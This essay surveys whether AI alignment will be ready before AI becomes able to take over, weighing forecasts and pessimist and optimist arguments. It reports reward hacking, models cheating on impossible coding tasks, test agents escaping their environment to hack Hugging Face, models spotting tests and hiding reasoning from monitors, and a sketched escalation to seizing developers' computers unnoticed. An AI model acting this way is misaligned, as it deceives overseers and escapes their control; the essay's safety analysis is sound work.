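# Will humanity get advanced AI safety right in time? The pessimistic case, the optimistic case and partial success

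## What does it mean to get AI safety right in time?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Part of the field deals with people who use AI to do damage, for instance to write malicious software or design a weapon. Another part deals with AI systems that act against the wishes of the people who built them. Timing is a problem for this second part because companies release more capable systems every few months, but researchers do not yet know how to make sure that a system more capable than any person would do what people want. They may learn how before or after someone builds such a system.

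The difficulty starts with how developers make AI models. They train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run it on enormous numbers of examples and tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs score better. This reliably produces a model that scores well, but the model may not have the goals the developers had in mind. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations it did not meet in training, which are the hard part. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, recalls a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which his team had trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. After the team trained it on poetry as well, it still answered questions decently but readily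 produced horrible poems about racism.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research and work. *Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. A large enough workforce of expert-level systems could be transformative even if none of them were superintelligent. Many forecasters prefer a looser term, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which each defines differently.

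An *AI takeover* is a state in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and people cannot stop them. The definition follows Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training technique behind modern chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026, he described AI systems that "call the shots" as humans do today. He said that an attempt by you, him or Donald Trump to stop them would be as useless as one person's attempt to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition or soon after it. His definition does not require those deaths, though, because people could survive a takeover and still lose the power to decide their own future. Some versions of that outcome are much worse than others.

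### Two uncertain dates

A takeover of this kind requires both misaligned goals and enough power to act on them. The *danger date* is when AI systems become able to take over if they are misaligned. The *readiness date* is when alignment methods, and the evidence that they work, are good enough for systems that powerful. Humanity gets AI safety right in time if the readiness date comes before the danger date.

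Nobody knows either date, so it helps to treat each as a spread of possibilities. Write D for the danger date and R for the readiness date. The chance of success is then:

P(R < D) = Σ P(D = t) × P(R < t | D = t)

To estimate the chance that alignment will be ready in time, one can take each period in which danger might arrive, multiply the chance that danger arrives then by the chance that alignment would be ready by then, and add up the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives danger a 40% chance of arriving by 2028, 30% between 2029 and 2035, and 30% later, and gives alignment a 5%, 30% and 70% chance of being ready in those three cases. The total is 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.21, or 32%, and about two-thirds of it comes from the case in which danger arrives late. A second person who has the same view of how hard alignment is, but puts 80% on danger by 2028 and 10% on each later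 period, would get a total of 14%, less than half the first person's estimate, only because they expect danger sooner.

The danger date is easy to confuse with related dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes between the date some capability first exists, the *point of no return*, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the date of a visible takeover. These dates could be far apart. A misaligned system might be able to take over but wait, or never try. People might also hand over so much of their economy and government to AI that they could no longer correct course, well before any AI system could win an open fight.

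People can improve the odds in three ways. The first is to bring readiness forward with more or better alignment research. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, is trying to do this by using mathematical models and small experiments to study problems that arise only above human level. The second way is to push danger back by slowing development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has published a plan for this, *AI 2040*, in which a verified deal between the United States and China holds superintelligence off until 2040. He explained it in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The third way is to reduce the loss if danger comes before readiness, for instance by hardening computer networks and preparing defences against engineered diseases.

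These efforts overlap. Irving points out that during a pause of a few months, developers could use training methods that run two to ten times slower than usual, which would be hard for a company to do in a race. Such a pause would move both the danger date and the readiness date, and its value depends heavily on how people use the time.

### What "solved" means

When people say that alignment is solved, or that it never will be, they may have any of three standards in mind.

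The lowest standard is that a method works on present models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent, trains a model to give the answers that human judges prefer. Thanks to this technique, chatbots mostly do what users ask, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Christiano told reporters that the technique "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

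A higher standard would require strong evidence that a method will work on superhuman systems. According to Irving, the leading companies plan to train models to have a good character, use capable models to supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this combination could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will. All the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and people can usually tell whether their work is good. Once models surpass their supervisors, they will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors, and existing experiments do not cover that situation.

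The highest standard is a guarantee, something like a mathematical proof that the system will behave as intended whatever happens. Kokotajlo distinguishes this from the standard of strong evidence. Under his plan, the project would begin with AI systems that do research and are honest and cooperative, but with no guarantee for every situation. These systems would then work on others that people can understand robustly or prove safe.

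Much disagreement comes from mixing up these standards. Irving says that he and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, argued about alignment when both worked at OpenAI. By Irving's account, Amodei thought that if a developer trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected some kind of break between human level and superintelligence. Amodei would therefore treat a well-behaved model as evidence about superintelligence, while Irving would treat it as evidence only about that model. Similarly, someone who complains that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and someone who replies that models behave better every year may both be right without answering each other.

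The readiness date defined above uses the middle standard, strong evidence. People who insist on a guarantee will put the date much later or may think it will never come, while those satisfied by good behaviour in present models may think it has nearly arrived.

### When danger might arrive

Forecasters usually predict when AI will reach a particular capability, rather than when it could take over, so the reader has to judge how far apart those two points are.

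Irving expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years but allows that it could take ten or twenty. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median is the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late. In July he told 80,000 Hours that his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

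That figure is already out of date. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An automated researcher might not be able to take over, but it would design its successors. If it were misaligned, people would be relying on it to build the systems that could take over. Alignment may therefore have to be ready when automated researchers arrive, rather than by the danger date itself.

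Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

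The number is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. OpenAI then published richer data of its own and found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). AI seems to be speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but it is much less clear by how much, or whether the same is true elsewhere.

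The very short forecasts also depend on each gain in speed helping to produce the next. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year *if* the acceleration compounds. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano put sustained acceleration at even odds two months before his lectures and now puts it at about two-thirds, based on data he calls low-confidence. In a podcast that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He has also come closer than most to forecasting the danger date itself, telling BetaKit and other media that there is a "real chance", within something like six to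 18 months, of AI systems that humanity would find it very hard to defeat if they fought openly for control. Mowshowitz is a little more cautious than Kokotajlo's group and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other people expect slower progress. Irving is most uncertain about whether models will remain much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that require judgement and long-term planning, though he thinks people overstate this obstacle. Mother Jones describes critics who take the risks seriously but doubt there will be a runaway explosion. The gains of the last few years came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue, and greater skill at AI research might not be enough to cause explosive growth. AI could still surpass people in many fields in that case, but less suddenly.

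Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can also differ because people define it differently. AI could automate AI research well before it outperformed nine in ten lawyers and head teachers, so two people who agree about the technology may name very different years for AGI. But people also disagree about the technology itself, in particular whether automated AI research would keep speeding up further research.

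The best recent evidence for long timelines comes from records of actual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and nine at Google. Estimates from benchmarks, the standardised tests behind most forecasts, are 33 and 41 times as long. But a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take AI less than two years at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo estimated in April. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's real-world figure rose far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the short timelines will prove wrong.

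Christiano's counterexample is a test built from freelance jobs of about ten hours. He said AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year ago and do around 40% now, Infobae reported. The two findings can both be true, because 40% is well below the 80% success rate that Naam demands. A few people reject the whole exercise. The cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming. The forecasters with the shortest timelines have warned against treating their dates as fixed, writing in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they "cannot confidently predict a specific year".

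### Why the readiness date has no forecast

Forecasters can at least estimate when AI will become dangerous by extending trends in test scores, task lengths and the pace of research inside companies. No comparable trend tracks progress toward being ready, and it is hard to see how one could. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo calls the time alignment will take a "big unknown", mainly because failures can stay hidden. A capable, misaligned model that understood its own situation might behave well until it no longer needed to, in which case a long run of clean tests would look the same whether or not alignment had worked.

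Irving notes that mistakes are easier to correct in capability research than in alignment research. If an experiment yields a weak model, the developers notice and try again, and forecasters can count the attempts. A serious enough alignment failure may allow no second attempt. Alignment progress is also hard to forecast because, as Christiano told BetaKit, it is unclear which of the rival approaches will succeed, or when. He puts the chance that his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, succeeds at closer to 10% than 50%, without giving a date.

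Kokotajlo comes closest to a forecast, estimating how much time would be needed under different conditions. He thinks a few months will probably not be enough, and probably not a year either. If only humans did the research, a decade would probably not be enough. A few years might be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times faster than people. Irving allows that superintelligence might take another twenty years, which would leave time for that. But Kokotajlo's group now expects automated AI research in 2027, which would leave too little time unless somebody slowed development down.

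## Why might alignment not be solved before superhuman AI arrives?

A short timeline alone does not mean that alignment will come too late, because an easy problem might take only a year or two to solve. Pessimists also need a reason to think that alignment is harder than most engineering, or that people will handle it worse. Their argument has six premises, which different people have developed:

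1. Training rewards whatever scores well, so it can produce systems that pursue high scores rather than what their developers intended.
2. Developers test their methods on systems too weak to take over. The methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough.
3. People can check the work of AI systems below human level. Above that level, models increasingly shape the feedback that trains their successors.
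4. Failures can stay hidden, so trial and error may not reveal them.
5. Developers can retrain a weak model, but nobody can undo a takeover.
6. Competition leaves developers little room to restart a training run or to pay the *safety tax*, which is the extra time, money or lost performance that making a system safe costs.

Some people conclude that failure is nearly certain. Others conclude only that it is likely if development continues at its present pace.

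### Training for high scores

In his first Hinton Lecture, Christiano called it peculiar that people would end up in conflict with programs they wrote to do what they wanted. His explanation starts with the rewards models receive in training. Harry Booth explains in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the reward usually depends on the result and not on how the model got there, so a model that takes a shortcut gets the same reward as one that does the task properly.

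*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an agent its researchers had trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race. Human judges can also reward the wrong behavior. Models trained on people's approval often flatter them, and Booth notes that some indulge users' delusions.

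Punishing a model for cheating, the obvious remedy, may teach it to cheat more carefully. MeteoWeb's *Il rischio di un controllo da parte dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), which reports on the lecture, states this without qualification, but the summary published with Christiano's own text says that it happens sometimes.

Alignment might not be solved in time partly because penalizing cheating during training can remove the clumsy kinds and leave the kinds that are hard to detect. Suppose a model gets one point for each success and succeeds 60% of the time when it works honestly. Cheating gets one point if graders miss it and loses one if they catch it. If graders catch half of all cheating, cheating averages zero points and honest work scores higher. But if the model stumbles on a kind of cheating that graders catch only 10% of the time, that kind averages 0.8 points, against 0.6 for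 honest work, and training will reinforce it.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, argues more broadly that "you don't get what you train for". On the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, he and the host discussed how evolution gave people a taste for food that helped their ancestors survive, and how people then invented food that satisfies the taste but makes them ill. The example shows that selecting for one thing can produce creatures that want another. It is weaker evidence of how often this will happen in AI, because developers can inspect a model halfway through training and change what they reward, which evolution could not do.

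Developers may also learn to reward the way a model works as well as its results. Booth describes a technique for this that the startup Goodfire published in November 2026. Goodfire's researchers gave models maths puzzles along with a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training the models learned to open it almost every time. The researchers then penalised internal activity associated with cheating, which they detected with a *probe*, a tiny model that recognises when a larger model's internal activity matches a particular concept. Goodfire says this sharply reduces the models' tendency to cheat. So far it has tried the technique only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones, though it hopes the internal activity of larger models will be easier to interpret.

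Christiano expects that models trained in a hurry will pursue high scores in the real world too, and Mowshowitz sketches how that could escalate from cheating at maths puzzles to taking over the world. If a task is hard enough, the best way to get a high score is to take over the grading. If the developers would object, the system might also have to take over their computers, ideally without being noticed, and then stop anyone else who could undo this. Irving adds that gathering resources and keeping options open are ordinary parts of good planning. Training a model to plan better therefore also strengthens habits that would make it dangerous if it had the wrong goals.

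Mowshowitz also lists ways this escalation might stop. A system might collect its reward and seek no further control, or it might decide the plan was too risky. Today's reward hacking is good evidence that training can produce systems with the wrong aims, but much weaker evidence that those systems would attempt a takeover.

### Before and after

Developers can study a misaligned system that is too weak to take over, work out what went wrong and try again, but their solution has to work once a system is powerful enough to take over. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, call this the gap between before and after, and consider it the central difficulty. In a TED talk (*a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky*), Yudkowsky imagined people discovering that a clever idea which had worked on earlier systems stopped working once the AI became smarter than they were.

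In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes much the same gap in terms of a system's options. He calls situations where an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". His approach begins by making sure a system follows instructions on safe inputs. That good behaviour must then extend to dangerous inputs, where developers cannot simply test it. They could stage a fake opportunity to escape, but the test would work only if the system believed the opportunity was real.

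If the first dangerous AI system is nearly the same as the last safe one, alignment methods that worked on the safe one will probably work on the dangerous one too, but MIRI expects a large difference. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that in about a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest human professionals at Go to never losing to the best. AlphaGo Zero, a later system, surpassed every human player after three days of training that used no human games. MIRI also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that developers can often make an AI system bigger by connecting more chips.

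These are good reasons to doubt that AI will stall at human level, but they are weaker evidence about how fast it will move past that level. A Go program can play itself millions of times and gets the result as soon as each game ends, whereas few real-world projects give such quick and clear feedback. If AI moved past human level more slowly, researchers would have more chances to study systems that were almost dangerous.

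The first full-scale trial can badly surprise even experts with a good theory. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of six megatons and got fifteen. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, which was wrong under those conditions. The fallout killed an uncertain number of people and seriously exposed more than a thousand others to radiation. The designers survived and could correct their calculations, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody would get that chance with a misaligned superintelligence.

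### When models outgrow their supervisors

Irving describes the move from human level to superintelligence as a "phase shift", because people lose the ability to check a model's work. He doubts that good behaviour will survive the change, based on his experience with Sparrow, a DeepMind model that behaved well on factual questions but wrote racist poems. Irving says that when good behaviour in one area does not carry over to another, developers generally have to change the training data or the algorithm. Sparrow's developers could do that because anyone who read the poems could see that they were horrible. If a superhuman system failed in a similar way while designing a computer chip or a legal strategy, its supervisors might not recognise the failure.

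Sparrow dates from around 2022, and Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but he thinks AI companies rely on this too heavily. Sparrow shows that a model can seem to have learned a general rule, such as not being racist, when it has learned something much narrower, although one old model cannot show how a superintelligence would behave.

The problem could get worse from one generation of models to the next. Suppose people can judge model A's work well, and A helps them grade model B, whose work they only partly follow. B then helps them grade model C, whose work they cannot follow at all. If A gives slightly higher grades to reports that sound confident, B will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right, and may reward C for doing so even more. The chain could drift away from what people wanted without anyone building a malicious system. It might avoid this if each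 model caught more of its predecessor's mistakes than it added, but researchers have not yet been able to observe a chain that goes far beyond human ability.

According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow. They would then have to rely on AI to review other AI systems, some of which may be able to hide what they are doing. Developers already use weaker models to supervise stronger ones, and they read the notes that models write as they work through a problem. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano says that nobody has yet shown either method to be effective for controlling advanced systems.

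According to Christiano, a supervisor who cannot follow the reasons for an AI's decision can either approve it and see whether the results are good, or refuse it and permanently rule out a large range of things that AI could do. A company that always refused such decisions would be safer, but would probably lose business to one that did not.

### Failures that stay hidden

Christiano also said in his lectures that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This means people can learn less from a good test result.

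The size of the reduction follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. For a model that passes a safety test:

P(aligned | pass) = P(pass | aligned) × P(aligned) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass a safety test 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass should raise the developer's confidence that the model is aligned from 50% to about 83%. But if a misaligned model can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass should raise that confidence only to about 51%.

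Running a hundred more tests may not help much, because a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others, so the results are not independent. Pressure to release the model makes this worse. When a test finds a problem, developers retrain the model until the problem no longer shows up, which could mean the problem is gone or the model has learned to hide it.

Developers used to get some reassurance from a model's *chain of thought*, the notes it writes while solving a problem, which Booth compares to a maths student's scrap paper. But models can leave things out of these notes when they detect signs of monitoring, and increasingly they can solve problems without writing notes. Probes like Goodfire's look inside the model instead, so they might be harder for a misaligned model to fool. However, they can only detect concepts that researchers have already identified. A developer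 who uses a probe to decide which behaviour to penalise also risks training the model to cheat in ways the probe misses.

This premise is easy to overstate, because developers do find many failures, including repeated cases of their models cheating. But these discoveries provide little reassurance about the failures nobody has found, since a successful deception would go unrecorded. The premise gets stronger as models get better at recognising tests, and would get weaker if researchers found a way to read a model's goals directly.

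### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The fifth premise rests on Irving's point that a serious enough alignment failure may allow no second attempt. Yudkowsky says more bluntly that people would not get to learn from their mistakes because they would already be dead.

A takeover could be irreversible without killing everyone. According to Gibbs, Christiano thinks an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then took drastic action to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. The people trying to regain control would need support from a public that could not tell what was going on.

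People disagree more about whether a smaller failure could become irreversible. Christiano argues that an incident like the Hugging Face hack would be very hard to recover from if it involved a much more capable model. Mowshowitz agrees but suspects that many people do not, and calls this a key crux. Recovery could be hard partly because a company might not be able to afford to rebuild all its systems after its AI had spread through them, and every delay would make rebuilding harder.

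A failure could be worse than a harmless mistake but fall short of a takeover. A misaligned system might overestimate its strength, act too early and lose. The damage could be terrible, but people would then have proof of the danger and another chance to address it. Yudkowsky's version of the argument requires that people be unable to recover from the first serious failure. That could happen if a system understood its situation well enough to wait until it could win. A system that acted sooner, or many systems with different goals, might give people some warning.

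### Too little room for caution

The first five premises would be less frightening if developers could take as long as they needed, because they could stop at the first worrying sign, go back to an earlier model and train it differently. Christiano once said that competitive pressure is in some sense the only reason there is a problem.

The safety tax can be very large compared with one company's lead over another. In Irving's example, safer training methods run two to ten times slower, which would turn a three-month training run into one lasting between six months and two and a half years. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose its lead even at the low end. Restarting a run causes a similar delay. If developers find late in training that a model has learned to deceive them, they can throw away months of work, or patch the behaviour they noticed and hope that this is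 enough.

Stopping once a powerful system exists can also be dangerous. Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies' security is too weak (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a company built a very powerful model and delayed its release for safety reasons, he said, there would be a good chance that someone would steal the model or the techniques behind it, and the company would then be racing the thief. Christiano also doubts that the companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough for them to notice when things start going wrong. He therefore wants them to pause progress on algorithms now, before they have anything so dangerous to steal.

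Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals simply catching up, and that the best American companies could pause for a substantial period without losing their lead. He takes theft much more seriously. He considers it impossible to protect a model running on a large share of the world's AI chips from a hostile state, although a model that a company keeps to itself might have some chance.

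The time available for caution may also be shrinking. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #193*, Anthropic warns in a revised version of the filing required before it sells shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If AI speeds up the development of new models, a three-month safety check will set a company back by a larger share of the time between model generations.

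The sixth premise describes current behaviour well, but people could make it false by choosing not to compete. Irving estimates that a slowdown might need the agreement of fewer than ten people, mainly company bosses and the leaders of a few countries. But he complains that the bosses want to take only the steps that others take with them.

### Why an ordinary engineering problem could be enough

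According to an essay about steam engines, this argument can work even if alignment is not extraordinarily difficult. The essay responds to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) reproduces a graph by his colleague Chris Olah that shows different views of how hard AI safety is. One of the easier possibilities on the graph is that alignment is about as hard as building the steam engine. Hubinger thinks that if developers only had to train away bad behaviour that was easy to detect, alignment would be about that hard, and he would not expect them to fail.

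The essayist replies that people did not get steam engines right the first time. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, could not fix all its problems and eventually gave up. Others improved the design. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle, after four years of work. It had no brakes, because no earlier steam machine had needed them, and the story goes that he drove it into a wall.

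The essayist then asks the reader to imagine having Cugnot's job in 1765, except that any design mistake is fatal. The reader can study all the earlier pumps but has never heard of brakes or steering. The engineering is no harder than it was for Cugnot, but nobody can crash the first vehicle and then build a better one.

Alignment could go wrong in two ways. In the first, the leading developer builds a system that is nearly powerful enough to be dangerous, finds out how it is misaligned and fixes it. Reassured, the developer builds a more powerful system. The old fixes fail on the new system and need only small changes to work, but the system passes the tests that the earlier one failed. It then escapes from its test environment, persuades someone to let it out, or behaves well until the developer releases it. In the second, the developer knows exactly how to align the system but skips some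 of the work because it fears a competitor will finish first.

A developer could avoid the second failure by being careful, but the first could happen even to a careful developer with good reason to be pleased with earlier results. The comparison, however, depends mostly on the imaginary condition that any mistake is fatal. Cugnot's vehicle would have been much safer if he could have driven it at walking pace in an open field, and AI developers may be able to reduce the danger in a similar way by limiting what a new system can reach. The essayist accepts that the outlook depends on whether methods carry over to superintelligence. If alignment is easy and the methods do carry over, the essayist's rough estimate of the chance of extinction from misalignment falls to 10%.

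### Nearly certain or only likely?

MIRI defends something close to the strong conclusion. It says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods or understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Yudkowsky went further in his talk, saying that everyone will die if people try this. Both statements are conditional, and MIRI thinks governments could still prevent the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response.

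To be nearly certain of failure, someone has to believe strong versions of four of the premises: that training almost always produces the wrong goals, that the methods that seem to correct them almost always break on the first dangerous system, that developers almost always miss the failure, and that they have no way to recover from it. The change at human level makes it more plausible that the methods will break and that developers will miss it. MIRI thinks even a careful developer with no rivals would fail if it used today's methods, so competition is not essential to the argument.

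High confidence in the conclusion requires even higher confidence in each of the four steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole chain a 41% chance. To reach 95%, they would have to be nearly 99% sure of every step. Things could also go badly in other ways, so the total risk could be higher than the probability of this chain.

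The best objection is that nobody knows enough about how hard alignment is to be that sure. Researchers are poor at predicting breakthroughs, even their own. Wilbur Wright thought heavier-than-air flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build a plane that flew. Until a few years ago, only about 150 people worked full time on technical AI safety, so the lack of a solution is only weak evidence that the problem is close to impossible.

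Pessimists can reply that ignorance does not make success and failure equally likely. Someone who knows nothing about bridges should not give their first bridge a 50% chance of standing up. It may also be much easier to search for a system that performs well than to specify what it should want. This is a fair reply to anyone who finds uncertainty comforting, but AI developers do know something about shaping a model's behaviour. Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned. He would find it hard to choose between what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want, and would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about later models, but his experience is hard to reconcile with the idea that training almost never gives a model decent goals.

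This objection is much weaker against the moderate conclusion that failure is likely at the present pace. That conclusion requires only that training often gives models the wrong aims, that nobody has good evidence that today's fixes will work on much stronger systems, and that some serious failures will go unnoticed or be permanent. The argument then depends on competition to explain why developers would go ahead without that evidence. If they had ten years and were willing to use them, the same technical difficulties would be far less likely to end in disaster.

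Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took a similar position on an earlier version of the debate. He said in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he no longer found the central argument of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* very compelling, but still regarded AI safety as a high priority.

Christiano says he has no model or comparable past events for calculating the risk. He feels that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. He told Patel that the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He also thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Better grading and fixes for reward hacking should help with the next few generations of models, but after that he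 is largely hoping that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

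## Why do some researchers expect it to be solved, or solved well enough?

Optimists about AI safety are optimistic about different things. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks alignment is turning out to be easy. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he quit his job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, thinks people can solve the problem but haven't yet. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, agrees that a lot of work remains. He adds that humanity could survive even if somebody built a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

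If Garriga-Alonso is right, the readiness date has more or less arrived. Leike's view implies that it could still come before the danger date, as long as people keep working. Barak also thinks being late would do less harm than pessimists fear. Evidence for one of these views may not support the others. For example, a well-behaved chatbot is some evidence that alignment is easy, but no evidence that the world could restrain a hostile superintelligence.

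### Learning values from human text

In 2019, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known AI researchers, were still debating whether anyone could get an AI system to understand human values. It was reasonable to doubt this, given how the most impressive systems of the time learned. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nothing in those games could have taught it what people care about.

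Modern chatbots start with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of human-written text. A model that can predict how someone will respond to a broken promise has learned something about promises, so developers don't have to teach it ideas like harm or honesty from scratch. Anthropic relies on this when it trains its model Claude to follow a written constitution, because a model can apply a principle about being harmless only if it has already learned what harm is.

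Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default* argues that models understand these values and mostly act on them. He compares models to the world's smartest twelve-year-old, very nice and a bit naive. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. An AI model played a trader at a simulated firm. One colleague gave it an illegal tip about a merger, another said everyone was counting on it, and the model bought the shares. The model almost never did this when Apollo's researchers added instructions strongly discouraging this kind of behaviour, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model had been trying to do what its managers seemed to want.

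Pessimists reply that a model can understand values without acting on them, just as a con artist can understand honesty very well. Human writing is also full of ambition, rivalry and cruelty, so a model learns those patterns along with the kinder ones, and developers have to make sure it acts on the kinder ones. Apollo's result shows that clear instructions can determine which patterns a model acts on, whether good or bad. Leike says it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as smart.

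Some commenters on Garriga-Alonso's essay didn't recognise the models he described. One said that models lied to him every day, and shared a conversation in which ChatGPT had invented quotations from a scanned document. When Garriga-Alonso tried the same file, ChatGPT gave him a real quotation from memory, and didn't say that it couldn't read the document until he asked for more. He saw this mainly as a reliability problem, whereas the commenter complained that the inventions weren't random, because they looked exactly like what he had asked for. Another commenter cited Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time. It did this even when the prompt asked it to say if a task was impossible. This behaviour is what one would expect if training rewards work that looks good, though none of it resembles a plot to take over the world.

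After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, and they use far more of it than they did a few years ago. Garriga-Alonso expects the humanlike character from pretraining to survive, because he thinks reinforcement learning selects only weakly for dangerous traits. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic is less sure. He argues that if developers train models hard on long tasks that reward gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, only models that do those things will score well, however decent they were to begin with. He still thinks it quite plausible that things will work out. The argument from human text gives a good reason to expect a better starting point than people feared in 2019, but the starting point will matter less if developers keep adding reinforcement learning.

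### Why David Dalrymple changed his mind

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, used to run a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The plan was to contain very powerful AI systems, on the assumption that nobody could trust them, and to accept only work that came with a mathematical proof of its correctness. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes any more progress on alignment.

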